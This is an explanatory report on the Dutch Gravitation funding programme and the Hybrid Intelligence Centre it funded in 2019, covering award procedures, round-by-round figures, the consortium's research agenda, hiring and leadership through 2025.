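# The founding and Gravitation funding of the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre

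## How the Gravitation programme funds Dutch research

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research consortium in which six universities develop artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people. Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence, with the aim of extending human intellect rather than replacing it. According to Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research*, the consortium planned to build systems that cooperate with humans, adapt to changing circumstances and can explain their actions. In 2019 it won 19.0 million euros from Gravitation (Zwaartekracht in Dutch), a state programme that funds consortia of leading researchers for up to ten years of fundamental research.

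The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (OCW) and the Dutch Research Council (NWO) run Gravitation together. They launched it in 2012 as the successor to a "depth strategy" for research schools, which had made its last grants in 1998, according to *Government invests 167 million in top-level Dutch research* (2012) from NWO-I, the organisation that runs NWO's research institutes. At the start, the ministry and NWO wanted closer collaboration between the best researchers and a more distinct research profile for the universities. They also expected the consortia to help the "top sectors" of Dutch economic policy and to contribute to the European Union's research agenda. The economic aim is less prominent in later announcements. Jet Bussemaker, the minister who announced the 2017 awards, stressed free, curiosity-driven research. *World class research receives Gravitation grants*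 (2024), a notice from EWUU, an alliance of institutions in Eindhoven, Wageningen and Utrecht, gives the goals as innovation, excellence and the international position of Dutch research.

### From proposal to award

Gravitation funds consortia whose members come from several institutions and may work in one discipline or in many. Each consortium has one main applicant and several co-applicants. All twelve winning teams of 2017 and 2019 had five co-applicants, as did the two physics teams that won in 2012. This suggests that the number is fixed, although the announcements do not state such a rule. Consortia also include people other than the applicants. The 2019 awards also list research leaders, who are senior researchers in charge of parts of the work.

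Not all applicants have to work at universities. The 2017 winners included researchers from the Hubrecht Institute, the physics institute AMOLF and CWI, the national institute for mathematics and computer science. However, one university must serve as official secretary (penvoerder), representing the consortium to the funder. This is usually the main applicant's own university, as VU Amsterdam was for hybrid intelligence. An exception was a 2017 programme on innovation in the ancient world, for which Ineke Sluiter of Leiden University was main applicant and Radboud University was official secretary.

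Applicants qualify for Gravitation funding by their scientific standing. In 2012 Bussemaker described the target as research that is among the best in the world or could become so. University of Groningen's *Millions in grants for UG researchers from Gravitation programme* (2017) adds that the researchers must do innovative and influential work in their fields. For the 2019 round, Utrecht University said the programme was for consortia with the potential to become world leaders in their discipline. None of these descriptions prescribes a subject. The 2017 winners ranged from quantum software to Greco-Roman antiquity, and in 2019 a proposal on AI competed with one on the microbes around plant roots.

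In 2012 NWO received 42 Gravitation proposals, and its governing board appointed an international committee to select among them. The members were leading researchers with a broad knowledge of science and experience of large consortia. Because proposals from all fields competed with one another, they had to compare research mostly outside their own fields. In 2017, according to NWO-I's *'Zwaartekracht' for Dogterom and Buhrman*, expert referees assessed the proposals alongside an independent international committee.

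NWO's board uses the committee's selection to advise the ministry on which applications to fund, and the ministry then decides. In 2012 the ministry accepted NWO's recommendation of six consortia without changes. *Evaluation of the gravity programme* (2023), by the research firm Dialogic, describes the same division of roles, with NWO carrying out the selection and the ministry allocating and managing the money.

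These details about the committee and the referees apply to the 2012 and 2017 rounds. The Hybrid Intelligence consortium won its award in the 2019 round, after those two and before Dialogic's 2023 description. The division of roles was the same before and after 2019, so that year's consortia very probably went through a similar procedure, but the rules can differ from one call to the next.

### Why "NWO grant" is a loose description

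Winners often call a Gravitation award an NWO grant, although the ministry funds it. Erik Verlinde, the main applicant of a theoretical physics consortium that won in 2012, did so in the announcement by D-ITP (2012), the institute that the award helped to set up. The same announcement names the ministry as the funder. TU Eindhoven's *Networks*, a database entry on another Gravitation award, mentions "direct government funding" but lists NWO as the granting organisation.

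Applicants deal with NWO during the competition, but NWO neither takes the final decision nor provides the money. Gravitation therefore belongs to a different part of the Dutch funding system from ordinary NWO grants.

Dutch policy documents divide public research money into streams. The first stream is a lump sum that the ministry pays directly to each university, which decides how to divide it among its faculties and departments. The second stream goes to researchers through NWO, which awards it in competitions. In the 2018 budget, the research part of the first stream came to 2,491 million euros, while 691 million went to fundamental research through NWO, according to the minister's answers to questions from the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2018).

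Dialogic places Gravitation in the first stream because the institutions receive the money as part of their government financing. Universities get their lump sum without competing for it, but Gravitation chooses between competing proposals, much as the second stream does, and its money is meant for the programme of one consortium.

Whether the money comes through the ministry or NWO probably matters very little to a researcher on a ten-year contract. The five-yearly review *Evaluatie NWO* (2026) describes NWO as an independent administrative body under the ministry, and 794 million of its 877 million euro budget for 2018 came from the ministry. Most of the money therefore comes from the ministry either way. But a minister answers for a Gravitation award, because the minister decides on the programme and can in principle depart from NWO's advice. The ministry also holds the money for it, separately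 from the budget NWO uses for its own competitions.

### Six rounds compared

Between 2012 and 2023 the ministry and NWO completed six rounds. Dialogic's *Evaluation of the Gravity Programme* (2024) reports that 38 consortia received 850 million euros in total. That is an average of about 22 million euros per consortium. The rounds have been irregularly spaced. A team that missed out in 2013 had to wait until 2017 for another chance, while the 2022 and 2023 rounds were only a year apart.

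Figures for the later rounds come from universities involved in winning projects. *Gravitation grant of 21.9 million euros for research into how brains function*, a Radboud University announcement republished by India Education Diary, covers the 2022 round. The University of Twente's *UT scientists involved in three Gravitation projects* covers the 2023 round, whose results came out in March 2024.

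| Round | Applications | Awards | Total (million euros) | Average per award (million euros) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 42 | 6 | 167 | 27.8 | NWO-I |
| 2013 | – | 6 | about 154 | about 26 | Remainder of Dialogic's totals |
| 2017 | 37 | 6 | 112.8 | 18.8 | NWO-I |
| 2019 | – | 6 | 113.5 | 18.9 | Sum of the awards listed by Utrecht University |
| 2022 | 40 | 7 | just over 142 | 20.3 | India Education Diary |
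| 2023 | – | 7 | 160.5 | 22.9 | University of Twente |

The row for 2013 is what remains of Dialogic's totals after subtracting the other five rounds, so its amounts are approximate.

The first round had the highest average award per consortium, but the amounts varied widely. A nanoscience programme based in Delft received 35.9 million euros, nearly twice the 18.3 million that went to Verlinde's theoretical physicists. In 2017 the ministry gave every winner 18.8 million, according to LNVH's *NWO* (2017), a notice from the Dutch network of women professors. In 2019 the awards ranged only from 17.4 to 20.3 million. The 19.0 million for hybrid intelligence was typical of that round and somewhat below the average for the whole programme. Over ten years, it amounts to 1.9 million euros a year, shared by six universities.

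In the rounds with a known number of applications, between 14 and 18 per cent succeeded. In 2012, 36 teams were unsuccessful. By comparison, in 2017 NWO funded 30 per cent of all applications to its own competitions, and 17 per cent of those to its talent schemes, which support individual researchers. A Gravitation proposal therefore had about the same chance as an application for a personal talent grant, though the Gravitation grant was far larger and an entire team had to prepare the bid.

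Gravitation is small compared with the universities' regular income. If all 38 programmes had run at the same time, each for ten years, they would have cost about 85 million euros a year, or roughly 3 per cent of the research part of the first stream in 2018. The programme stands out for the size and length of each award. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the minister who announced the 2022 awards, argued that top-level research "requires peace and quiet" and that long-term money provides it. *Evaluatie NWO* lends some support to that argument, finding that researchers had come to depend more on temporary funding, from NWO among others, for their career prospects. Ten-year awards remove part of that uncertainty, but only for the few dozen groups that receive them.

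### The 2024 evaluation

NWO commissioned Dialogic to examine whether the programme was effective, efficient and still relevant. Dialogic, which calls it the "Gravity Programme" on its English pages, studied documents, conducted interviews and surveyed applicants. In September 2023 it planned to question unsuccessful applicants as well as winners, a sensible choice because winners have reason to favour the scheme. It also planned to survey international peers of some consortia about the quality of the consortia's science, but the July 2024 summary lists only the documents, interviews and applicant survey as methods.

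Dialogic called Gravitation a unique instrument because it funds large-scale, curiosity-driven research by consortia over a long period. It found no other programme, at NWO or elsewhere, that could achieve the same objectives. It reported that the programme has prestige and attracts talent from abroad, and that new consortia have emerged and make an effort to develop talent. It also judged the scientific quality positively, citing international awards, invitations to give keynote lectures and more international collaboration.

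Readers can use the list of Dutch funding schemes to check the claim that no comparable programme exists. Awards and keynotes are weaker evidence, because the committee selects researchers who are already at the top of their fields and would have received many of these honours without the money. Comparing the winners with teams that narrowly missed funding would help show what Gravitation added.

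Dialogic also observed that excellence is concentrated at universities, which organise internally and with one another to form strong consortia. This fits the programme's original purpose of giving universities a more distinct profile. It also suggests that the competition begins well before NWO receives a proposal, when universities choose which teams to put forward.

Dialogic's criticisms were mild. It wrote that the expectations of consortia "could be clearer" and raised the possibility of setting target values for them. Targets fit poorly with curiosity-driven research, which Dialogic praised in the programme, because a consortium with fixed ten-year goals has less room to follow an unexpected result. But without any stated expectations, the ministry and the consortium have little to measure ten years of work against. Mid-term reviews and final evaluations are gentler tools than numerical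 targets. In 2018 the minister told parliament that both were proven methods for research programmes, though the question concerned new investments and not Gravitation.

Dialogic's other criticism was that the consortia could learn more if NWO gave them more support. Consortia in very different fields face many of the same practical problems, such as recruiting doctoral students at several universities at once or keeping a programme together when a leading researcher leaves, and NWO is the only organisation that has dealt with every consortium since 2012. NWO published the evaluation together with a response from its board.

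Gravitation's position in 2026 is less clear. In June the ministry told parliament how it intends to spend an extra 428 million euros a year on research and science. In the letter, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), the ministry favours existing instruments, including research infrastructure, European partnerships and "sector plans" that divide specialisms between universities. Gravitation is not among them, but the ministry could still pay for another round from its existing budget.

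## The 2019 proposal and the award

The main applicant was Frank van Harmelen, a professor at VU Amsterdam who studies how computers represent and reason with knowledge. The proposal was titled "Hybrid Intelligence: augmenting human intellect". The consortium later released a public version. According to Cultural AI's *Hybrid Intelligence*, this version contains the objectives, the four original research lines and the evaluation metrics. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* quotes the proposal's central challenge, "to build intelligent systems that augment and amplify rather than replace human intelligence".

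After they won, the applicants argued their case at greater length in van Harmelen's essays and talks and in a research agenda that the consortium's members published in August 2020. These texts show the reasoning behind the bid, but their wording may differ from what the selection committee assessed.

### The case against replacement

In April 2020, van Harmelen's essay *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* criticised what he called the "replacement modus" of AI, the often unspoken assumption that machines will take over people's work. The essay opened with predictions by Geoffrey Hinton and The Guardian. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists", because software would soon read medical images better than people. The Guardian had written in 2015 that "From 2020, you will be a permanent backseat driver". *Hybrid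 Intelligence*, van Harmelen's lecture slides from the same year as the essay, added Elon Musk's 2015 guess that fully autonomous cars were about three years away.

When the essay appeared, the dates predicted for self-driving cars had arrived or passed, but Hinton's five years were not yet up. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Why don't humans and machines get along?* reports that van Harmelen told a medical audience in June 2022 that neither prediction had come true. The missed dates show that the forecasters expected progress too soon, but not that machines will never do the work, so the applicants needed a further argument.

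Van Harmelen also argued that replacement "makes little scientific sense", because human and artificial intelligence will probably turn out to be very different. He compared them to the flight of birds and aeroplanes, and likened replacing one with the other to squeezing a round peg into a square hole. The comparison supports his argument less than he thought. Aeroplanes fly very differently from pigeons, but they are better at carrying mail. A machine that works differently from a person may still be able to do that person's job if it has the abilities the job requires.

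Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, accept that the AI of 2019 surpassed people in many tasks of pattern recognition, reasoning and optimisation, but write that it fell short on general knowledge of the world, common sense and collaboration. It was also poor at adapting to new circumstances, following norms and explaining itself. They call such systems "idiots savants", experts within a very narrow range, and warn that users may overestimate that range and deploy a system for tasks it cannot do. Van Harmelen's slides give the example of face recognition trained on white faces. In Innovation Origins' *The next step for artificial intelligence* (2020), he said that a system could analyse an X-ray very well without knowing whether the patient was old or young, had been treated before or was ill at all.

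Akata and colleagues write that people handle probabilities poorly, think short-term, favour their own group and tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. They want machines to challenge such thinking while people keep making the decisions. VU Amsterdam's web page *Gravitation project* goes too far when it describes computers as "unaffected by bias". Van Harmelen's example of face recognition contradicts this, and Akata and colleagues warn against replacing human biases with those of machines.

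An argument based on what machines cannot do weakens as they improve. In Ammodo's 2023 interview *Frank van Harmelen*, Van Harmelen acknowledged that the release of ChatGPT had "dramatically changed our research field" and said he had given up predicting the future. But he had also called replacement "socially unattractive", an objection that holds however capable machines become.

### The four research lines

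The applicants turned the missing abilities into four research lines, for collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable hybrid intelligence. The initials spell CARE.

The collaborative research line concerns how AI systems can work in synergy with people. Akata and colleagues argue that to become a partner, a machine needs a "theory of mind", a model of what others know, believe and want. People also reason about what others think about them, as in "She thinks that I plan to go right", which researchers call second-order theory of mind. In earlier simulations by consortium members, software agents benefited from this second-order reasoning in both competitive and cooperative situations. The applicants also wanted to go beyond "human-in-the-loop" learning, in which people give a system feedback as it learns. They wanted people and systems to take account of each other.

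The adaptive line studies how such systems can learn from people and their surroundings while the team, the task and the users' wishes keep changing. A system that goes on learning after its release may learn something unsafe, so its designers have to limit how it can change. Van Harmelen's slides describe several ways to do this. Designers can penalize an action in the system's reward so that the system learns to avoid it, or forbid the action with an explicit rule. They can also restrict what the system tries out while it learns.

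The responsible line concerns ethical and legal behaviour, and Akata and colleagues divide it in two. Under "ethics in design", the developers work out whose values are at stake and build the system accordingly. Under "ethics by design", the system itself reasons about the ethical and legal consequences of its actions. It might apply a moral theory that its developers have programmed, or norms that its users supply while working with it. Van Harmelen notes in his slides that both versions assume a moral theory that someone can encode, which is a large assumption.

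The explainable line covers how people and AI systems can explain their goals and strategies to each other. A faithful explanation describes how the system actually reached its decision. The slides contrast this with a "rational reconstruction", which justifies the decision but need not match how the system reached it. People rarely want the full causal story. Someone who asks why a cup fell expects to hear "because I dropped it", without the law of gravity. But a short, satisfying answer may be unfaithful. Akata and colleagues want explanations to increase users' trust, which is misplaced if the explanation does not match how the system works.

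The four research lines also conflict with each other. Akata and colleagues point out that a highly adaptive system is harder to explain, because it must track all its changes to reconstruct why it made a particular decision at a particular time.

### The planned demonstrations

The applicants promised to demonstrate hybrid intelligence in education, healthcare and science. According to the University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019), virtual agents and robots would help children with concentration problems study. They would also entertain and inform children during long stays on cancer wards. In science, virtual agents would analyse the literature on a large scale, formulate hypotheses and help design experiments.

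Akata and colleagues develop each of these into a scenario. A small robot joins a remedial teacher and a therapist in planning lessons for a child with learning difficulties. A robot dog accompanies a teenager with leukaemia, answers simple questions about diet or the day's schedule, and passes medical questions to the right member of staff. A pharmaceutical researcher and a virtual assistant discover within a day that earlier tests of a promising compound had failed, a search that would otherwise take weeks.

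The work with children began before the award. Akata and colleagues cite a study from May 2019, three months earlier, in which researchers tested ways for a robot to get acquainted with 75 children aged 8 to 11. Some of the robot's behaviours worked much better than others. All three scenarios had early implementations, but the consortium called the results preliminary.

The plan for science was the most ambitious. VU Amsterdam describes a computer called "A.I.nstein" that would contribute to every step of a scientific publication as a co-author. In June 2020 van Harmelen told Innovation Origins that the group wanted to publish the first such article within five years. The computer would have to read the literature, think up questions, carry out experiments, interpret the data and help write the text. This plan is harder to reconcile with the programme's aim of not replacing people than the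 plans for the classroom and the hospital. There, the applicants could say which tasks would stay with people, such as answering complex medical questions or responding to a child's social situation, whereas the computer co-author would take part in all of a scientist's tasks.

### Where the bid came from

TU Delft called the programme's central question "radically different" from mainstream AI, which it described as aiming at autonomous systems that can replace people. But the idea was already popular among European researchers. In 2018 Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek called for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) in *A European Vision for AI*. Researchers from 20 European countries signed a letter in support. According to DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, they wanted AI that "complements, rather than replaces, human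 intelligence", wording very close to that of the Dutch proposal. Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University, later took part in the Hybrid Intelligence programme.

Van Harmelen supported CLAIRE before he won the grant. In October 2018 he and Hoos gave a joint interview to I/O Magazine (2018), which includes the statement that human and machine intelligence "need to collaborate". Amsterdam Data Science's *Frank van Harmelen in I/O Magazine on CLAIRE* reports that he also warned that Europe could lose its strong position in AI through lack of investment, and that both men thought the Netherlands was doing badly.

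After the award, Hoos told Leiden University that the emerging European focus on human-centred AI had "strongly informed" the programme, and that the programme drew heavily on CLAIRE's vision. As a founder of CLAIRE, he had reason to stress the link, but the dates and the shared wording support his account. An undated list from CLAIRE also names van Harmelen as co-chair of its Dutch group. The group's members included Hoos and two others from the consortium, Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft and Bart Verheij of Groningen. This evidence makes CLAIRE a likely source of the bid's ideas, but it does not establish who first suggested applying to Gravitation.

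In *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, an announcement by Amsterdam Data Science, van Harmelen said that four of the six principal investigators were active in that organisation, which brings together data researchers in the city. He credited it with helping to form the collaborations that such a large grant requires. His praise may be generous, since the organisation itself published it.

### The announcement of 30 August 2019

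NWO announced the winners on 30 August 2019. Zierse and Wassink, reporting for TU Delft's news site Delta, write that NWO received 34 applications and the ministry funded six. This success rate of just under 18 per cent was at the upper end of the range for other rounds. They also mention an international evaluation committee, and University of Groningen (2019) confirms that NWO ran the selection for the ministry, as in earlier rounds.

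Utrecht University lists all six awards:

| Programme | Subject | Official secretary | Award (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAINSCAPES | How risk genes contribute to brain disorders | VU Amsterdam | 19.6 |
| MiCRop | Root microbes that help crops withstand stress | University of Amsterdam | 20.3 |
| New Science of Mental Disorders | Mental illness as a network of interacting symptoms | University of Amsterdam | 19.3 |
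| Exposome-NL | Effects of environment and lifestyle on chronic disease | Utrecht University | 17.4 |
| Hybrid Intelligence | AI that works with people | VU Amsterdam | 19.0 |
| Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies | How new technologies challenge moral concepts | University of Twente | 17.9 |

The six awards add up to 113.5 million euros, and University of Twente's *Gravitation grant for innovative outlook on the social and ethical challenges* gives the same total. Zierse and Wassink give 113.8 million. Rounding could explain the difference only if each award had been rounded down by the maximum of 0.05 million, which is very unlikely, so the lower total is almost certainly right.

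Another winner, Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, also covers AI, alongside robots, synthetic biology and climate technology. It was the first philosophy project to win Gravitation funding. Its researchers study how such technologies unsettle ideas like autonomy and responsibility, while the Hybrid Intelligence consortium set out to build systems with those values in mind. TU Delft's *EEMCS active in three new Gravitation programmes* (2019) reports that Jonker had a part in both from the start. Together the two programmes received 36.9 million euros, almost a third of the money in the round, although only part of the ethics programme concerned AI.

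### How large the grant was

Sources differ on the size of the Hybrid Intelligence award. Utrecht University, TU Delft and Leiden University (2019) give 19 million euros in their lists of awards. Amsterdam Data Science announced 20 million, and van Harmelen used the same figure in later slides. The University of Groningen gave 19.0 million in its list of awards and "nearly EUR 20 million" in its article about the project, published the same day.

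The award was 19.0 million, and the figure of 20 million is rounded up. An award of 20 million would have brought the round's total to 114.5 million, more than either published total.

Innovation Origins called the award the largest research grant ever given to AI in the Netherlands, and Amsterdam Economic Board reported in 2022 that people still regarded the project as the country's largest in AI research. Both articles were about van Harmelen and neither gave a ranking, but the claim is plausible because he and Hoos were complaining about low Dutch investment at the time.

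Spread over ten years, the grant comes to 1.9 million euros a year, or about 317,000 for each of the six universities if they shared it equally. Van Harmelen wrote that over 50 PhD students and postdocs would work on the programme. If the consortium spent the whole grant on them, it would have at most 380,000 euros for each. For a PhD student on the usual four-year Dutch contract, that is 95,000 euros a year, with nothing left for robots, travel, meetings or management.

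The other winners had similar resources. Zierse and Wassink report that the six consortia planned to appoint an average of 36 PhD students, 14.5 postdocs and 1.5 tenure-track researchers. The average award was 18.9 million euros, or about 364,000 euros per planned appointment.

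## How the six universities set up and ran the centre, 2019 to 2026

### The members

The six applicants in 2019 came from four of the six universities. The University of Groningen lists them as Frank van Harmelen (the main applicant) and Piek Vossen of VU Amsterdam, Maarten de Rijke and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft, and Rineke Verbrugge of Groningen. Utrecht University had no applicant but took part through three research leaders, Frank Dignum, Linda van der Gaag and Henry Prakken.

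Leiden took part through Holger Hoos and Jonker, who has a second chair there. According to Leiden-Delft-Erasmus Universities' *Hybrid intelligence and the computer as a sheepdog for humans*, Jonker had worked in Delft since 2006 and became a part-time professor at Leiden's computer science institute in 2017. She said the Leiden post let her see connections with other disciplines that she could not see from Delft, and that hybrid intelligence would depend heavily on fields such as psychology. The post also allowed Leiden University to present her, one of the six applicants, as a Leiden professor.

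The research agenda that the consortium published in August 2020 has 26 authors, close to the 30 or so staff members whom van Harmelen expected to take part. Counting them by university gives a fuller idea of who was involved:

| University | Applicants in 2019 | Authors of the 2020 research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| VU Amsterdam | 2 | 7 |
| TU Delft | 1 | 7 |
| University of Amsterdam | 2 | 5 |
| University of Groningen | 1 | 3 |
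| Utrecht University | 0 | 3 |
| Leiden University | 0 | 1 |

Jonker is counted under Delft here, as she is in the paper by Akata and colleagues. Delft had as many authors as VU Amsterdam but only one applicant. The two Amsterdam universities together had four of the six applicants and almost half the authors.

The University of Twente became the seventh university in the centre when it joined as an associate partner in 2021. It lists Birna van Riemsdijk as its contact person. She had signed the research agenda as a member of TU Delft, so Twente's entry was probably connected to her move. Twente does not explain what an associate partner is or whether it receives any of the grant. Van Harmelen has since spoken of seven universities, but VU Amsterdam still lists the original six on its project page.

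Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* also lists five outside organisations as partners. Two of them, CLAIRE and Amsterdam Data Science, were connected to the bid. The others are the Dutch Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, the Humane AI network and a Swedish research programme on AI and society.

### How VU Amsterdam ran the centre

VU Amsterdam was the official secretary. Van Harmelen also described it as the programme's coordinator. TU Delft reported that the headquarters were in a new building on the VU campus. Van Harmelen was director from 2020, according to Ammodo's *Frank van Harmelen on how humans and machines can work together successfully*.

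The researchers stayed at their own universities. In September 2023 van Harmelen told Ammodo that each of the seven had three or four research groups in the centre, or 21 to 28 in total. Recruits joined one of these groups. That same month, a researcher joined van Harmelen's group at VU Amsterdam to develop an assistant for decisions about patients' care as part of the centre. Some doctoral students also had supervisors from outside the consortium. Van Harmelen said the centre and the Gravitation programme on the ethics of disruptive technologies were jointly supervising students working on ethical guidelines for explainable AI.

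The universities' announcements and project pages name a coordinator and a director but don't mention an executive board, an advisory board or a rule for dividing the money. Such arrangements very probably exist, because more than twenty groups could hardly share a ten-year grant without some agreement on these matters. The author counts suggest that the six universities do not receive equal shares.

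### When the ten years began

The consortium held its kick-off meeting on 2 December. TU Delft's notice gives no year, but it must have been 2019, because the ministry made the award that August and van Harmelen described the consortium as "recently started" in an essay on hybrid intelligence dated 3 April 2020.

The universities date the programme differently. Twente gives 2019 to 2029, and Leiden gives 2020 to 2029. The University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence*, published in December 2023, reports that the programme had been running for nearly four years and had six to go. This suggests a start around January 2020 and an end around the end of 2029.

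A term from January 2020 to December 2029 fits all of this. The award and the kick-off would then date from 2019, and 2030 would come from adding ten years to 2020. The formal end date in the grant could still differ by some months, for instance if the ministry allowed an extension.

### The research agenda of August 2020

The consortium's first publication was *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, a cover feature in *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. Akata and colleagues review earlier work and list open questions for each of the four research lines.

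Their definition of hybrid intelligence is stricter than the slogan about not replacing people. It requires humans and machines together to achieve goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". A doctor who diagnoses better with a computer than without one does not meet this standard if the computer would do just as well alone. The standard becomes harder to meet as machines improve, because the human has to add something to a stronger machine.

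The consortium needed psychologists as well as computer scientists to answer some of the open questions. Researchers already knew a good deal about dividing tasks among software agents, but Akata and colleagues warn that these results may not apply to teams that mix people and software. People react differently from software when something unexpected happens, and they will not always accept orders from a machine. Other questions are more technical, such as how a learning system can adapt to changes in its users' preferences without relearning everything.

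By the first half of 2025, other researchers had cited the agenda hundreds of times, according to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*. In the same piece, Van Harmelen said the topic had gained momentum partly because of the agenda. The citations show that many researchers noticed it, but his claim about its influence is harder to check. He had told Ammodo that good ideas often arise in several places at once, and that groups in Germany and at Stanford were doing similar work under the name human-centred AI.

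### A conference of its own

The consortium also started a conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence (HHAI) to bring together researchers from other countries. The first edition took place at VU Amsterdam in the summer of 2022. Amsterdam Data Science, which hosted a meetup around it, called it the first international conference on the subject.

HHAI then moved to Munich, Malmö and Pisa. *Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Learning Organizations* (2025), a paper that Jonker co-wrote, appeared in the proceedings of the fourth edition, held in Pisa from 9 to 13 June that year. The conference had four editions in four years, three of them outside the Netherlands. This is better evidence of international interest than the citation count, because groups elsewhere had to host those three.

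### Three rounds of hiring

In April 2020 van Harmelen advertised the first 27 positions, about half the number planned for the ten years. He wanted to fill them before the summer.

Van Harmelen's slides for a talk at the research organisation TNO, very probably from mid-2025, list a first cohort of 30 PhD students and postdocs (2020 to 2023), a second of 20 (2023 to 2026), and another 25 whom the centre was about to hire (2025 to 2028). Each period covers four calendar years, the length of a PhD contract, so the dates probably refer to the contracts rather than to recruitment. This fits Groningen's account, in which the first group had almost finished its research in December 2023 and recruitment for the second had begun earlier that year.

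Magnet.me's *PostDoc in Hybrid Intelligence* (2025), a third-round vacancy posted on 26 May, was for someone to develop guardrails for conversational AI. One example was medical advice that takes a person's history into account.

The three cohorts add up to 75 people, about 50% more than the 50 or so originally planned. Split among all of them, the grant would provide about 253,000 euros each, or 63,000 a year over four years. The postdoc vacancy offered 4,227 euros a month, which is nearly 51,000 a year before holiday pay and the employer's contributions. Employing 75 people for four years each would therefore use almost the whole grant. Shorter postdoc contracts would partly explain how the centre could employ more people than planned, and the universities or outside partners may have paid for some positions.

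Van Harmelen told Ammodo in a September 2023 interview that the centre had around eighty PhD students, but the first two cohorts together came to 50 people, including postdocs. He may have included students in the participating groups who had other funding. The slides are the better source for the programme's own positions, because they give a number for each cohort and the first two add up to roughly what he had planned in 2020.

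### How the plan fared as AI improved

The promised work with children went ahead. In 2020 Jonker had complained that coaching systems kept people's interest for a few weeks at most. Van Harmelen's slides describe a 2022 study of this problem, in which a robot held five 15-minute conversations with each of 46 children aged 8 to 10 over two months. The researchers examined whether personal conversations kept the children engaged after the novelty had worn off.

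A robotic microscope at Erasmus MC, the university hospital in Rotterdam, became one of the centre's case studies. The hospital had bought it for microsurgery, and its surgeons were enthusiastic at first, but by 2022 the plastic surgeon Dalibor Vasilic was less pleased: "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it". The camera responded to spoken commands, such as to turn ten degrees, but could not anticipate the surgeon's next step. Vasilic asked whether hybrid intelligence could help. The centre also began work on a system for giving lifestyle advice to people with diabetes, which would involve their doctors, nurses and pharmacists without adding to their workload.

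These additions fitted easily into the 2019 plan. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a bigger change, and it came when the first doctoral students were well into their projects. In 2023, Van Harmelen told Ammodo that AI was now making more progress in a month than it normally made in a year.

In December 2023 Hayley Hung of TU Delft and Bart Verheij of Groningen looked back on the centre's first four years in an interview with I/O Magazine. Verheij considered large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, a game changer. His main example of the centre's own results was an experiment he ran with his doctoral student Cor Steging. They wrote a formal model of the rule in Dutch law that defines a tort, a wrong for which someone can claim damages. They used the model to generate example cases and trained a machine-learning system on those cases to see whether it would rediscover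 the rule.

The system gave mostly correct answers but did not learn the rule. Verheij and Steging could be certain of this because they had written the rule themselves, which is rarely possible with data from real court cases. Anyone who looked only at the share of correct answers would have trusted the system too much, so the experiment supports the consortium's emphasis on explanation. Verheij also concluded that machines could not yet do such work by themselves, but one legal rule is a narrow basis for that conclusion, which applies at most to the systems of 2023.

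The plan for science faced the strongest competition. At the halfway point, van Harmelen assessed how well AI could do each step of a research project. He judged that it was already quite good at reviewing literature and analysing data, and had become much better at helping to write articles. But he said it "still can't formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments", although that might change.

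VU Amsterdam's article with this remark is undated, but in it van Harmelen refers to recent months under Trump's leadership and to the Pisa conference as still to come, so he made the remark between late January and early June 2025. The proposal had promised virtual agents that would help with these same two things. Van Harmelen said the centre was still working to improve such tools, and his own five-year deadline for a computer co-author was almost up by then. Google DeepMind had meanwhile built an AI program that collaborates with scientists, a development the university described as "moving faster than expected".

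The remark was soon outdated. In October 2025 Dimitris Alivanistos, a doctoral student in van Harmelen's research group, defended a thesis on methods that predict new hypotheses from existing scientific work. The publisher Elsevier paid for his position through a joint laboratory, so the thesis was not a product of the Gravitation grant. Predicting hypotheses in this way is a narrower task than thinking up a research question from scratch, but more capable AI systems have since made the remark outdated in that broader sense too.

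Better AI also changed the argument for hybrid intelligence. In 2020, Akata and colleagues wrote that machines lacked general knowledge of the world. In *Hybrid Human-AI Intelligence to Strengthen the Reflective and Learning Capacity of Organisations*, Jonker (2025) instead identified the problem as a gap between what foundation models know and the context in which people use them. (Foundation models are large, broadly trained systems, such as those behind chatbots.) She argued that people with expertise in that context could bridge the gap. This is a more modest claim than the 2020 one and easier to defend when models have wide general knowledge. But it too would weaken if organisations gave their AI systems access to most of that context.

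### The centre since its halfway point

The centre may no longer organise its work around the four research lines. Cultural AI refers to "the original organisation into four interconnected research lines", which suggests that the consortium later changed it. But the universities have not announced a new division, and VU Amsterdam still presents all four lines on its project page. Each case study, such as the one on microsurgery, draws on several lines, so the consortium may have begun to organise its work around the case studies.

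The four have survived as research themes. Van Harmelen discussed them again in a podcast, and VU Amsterdam published excerpts in May as *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025). He thought the centre was making progress on collaboration, adaptation and explanation. Responsible behaviour had perhaps been the hardest, because researchers had found shared norms "quite elusive" when they tried to put them in a form a computer can work with. He saw no reason to drop the subject, and called it a strength of European AI.

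Neither Groningen's 2023 article nor VU Amsterdam's article at the halfway point mentions a formal midterm review. Both consist largely of researchers describing their own work, so they can't replace an outside assessment. The ministry or NWO may have held a review that the universities didn't report. The consortium planned to hire 25 more people in 2025, which indicates that it expected its funding to continue for the second half.

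The leadership changed at about the same time. In July 2025 Jonker became a professor for one day a week at VU Amsterdam, the consortium's official secretary, "to lead the Hybrid Intelligence Center". A conference biography from that September lists her as the centre's coordinator and TU Delft as her main employer. She was one of the original applicants.

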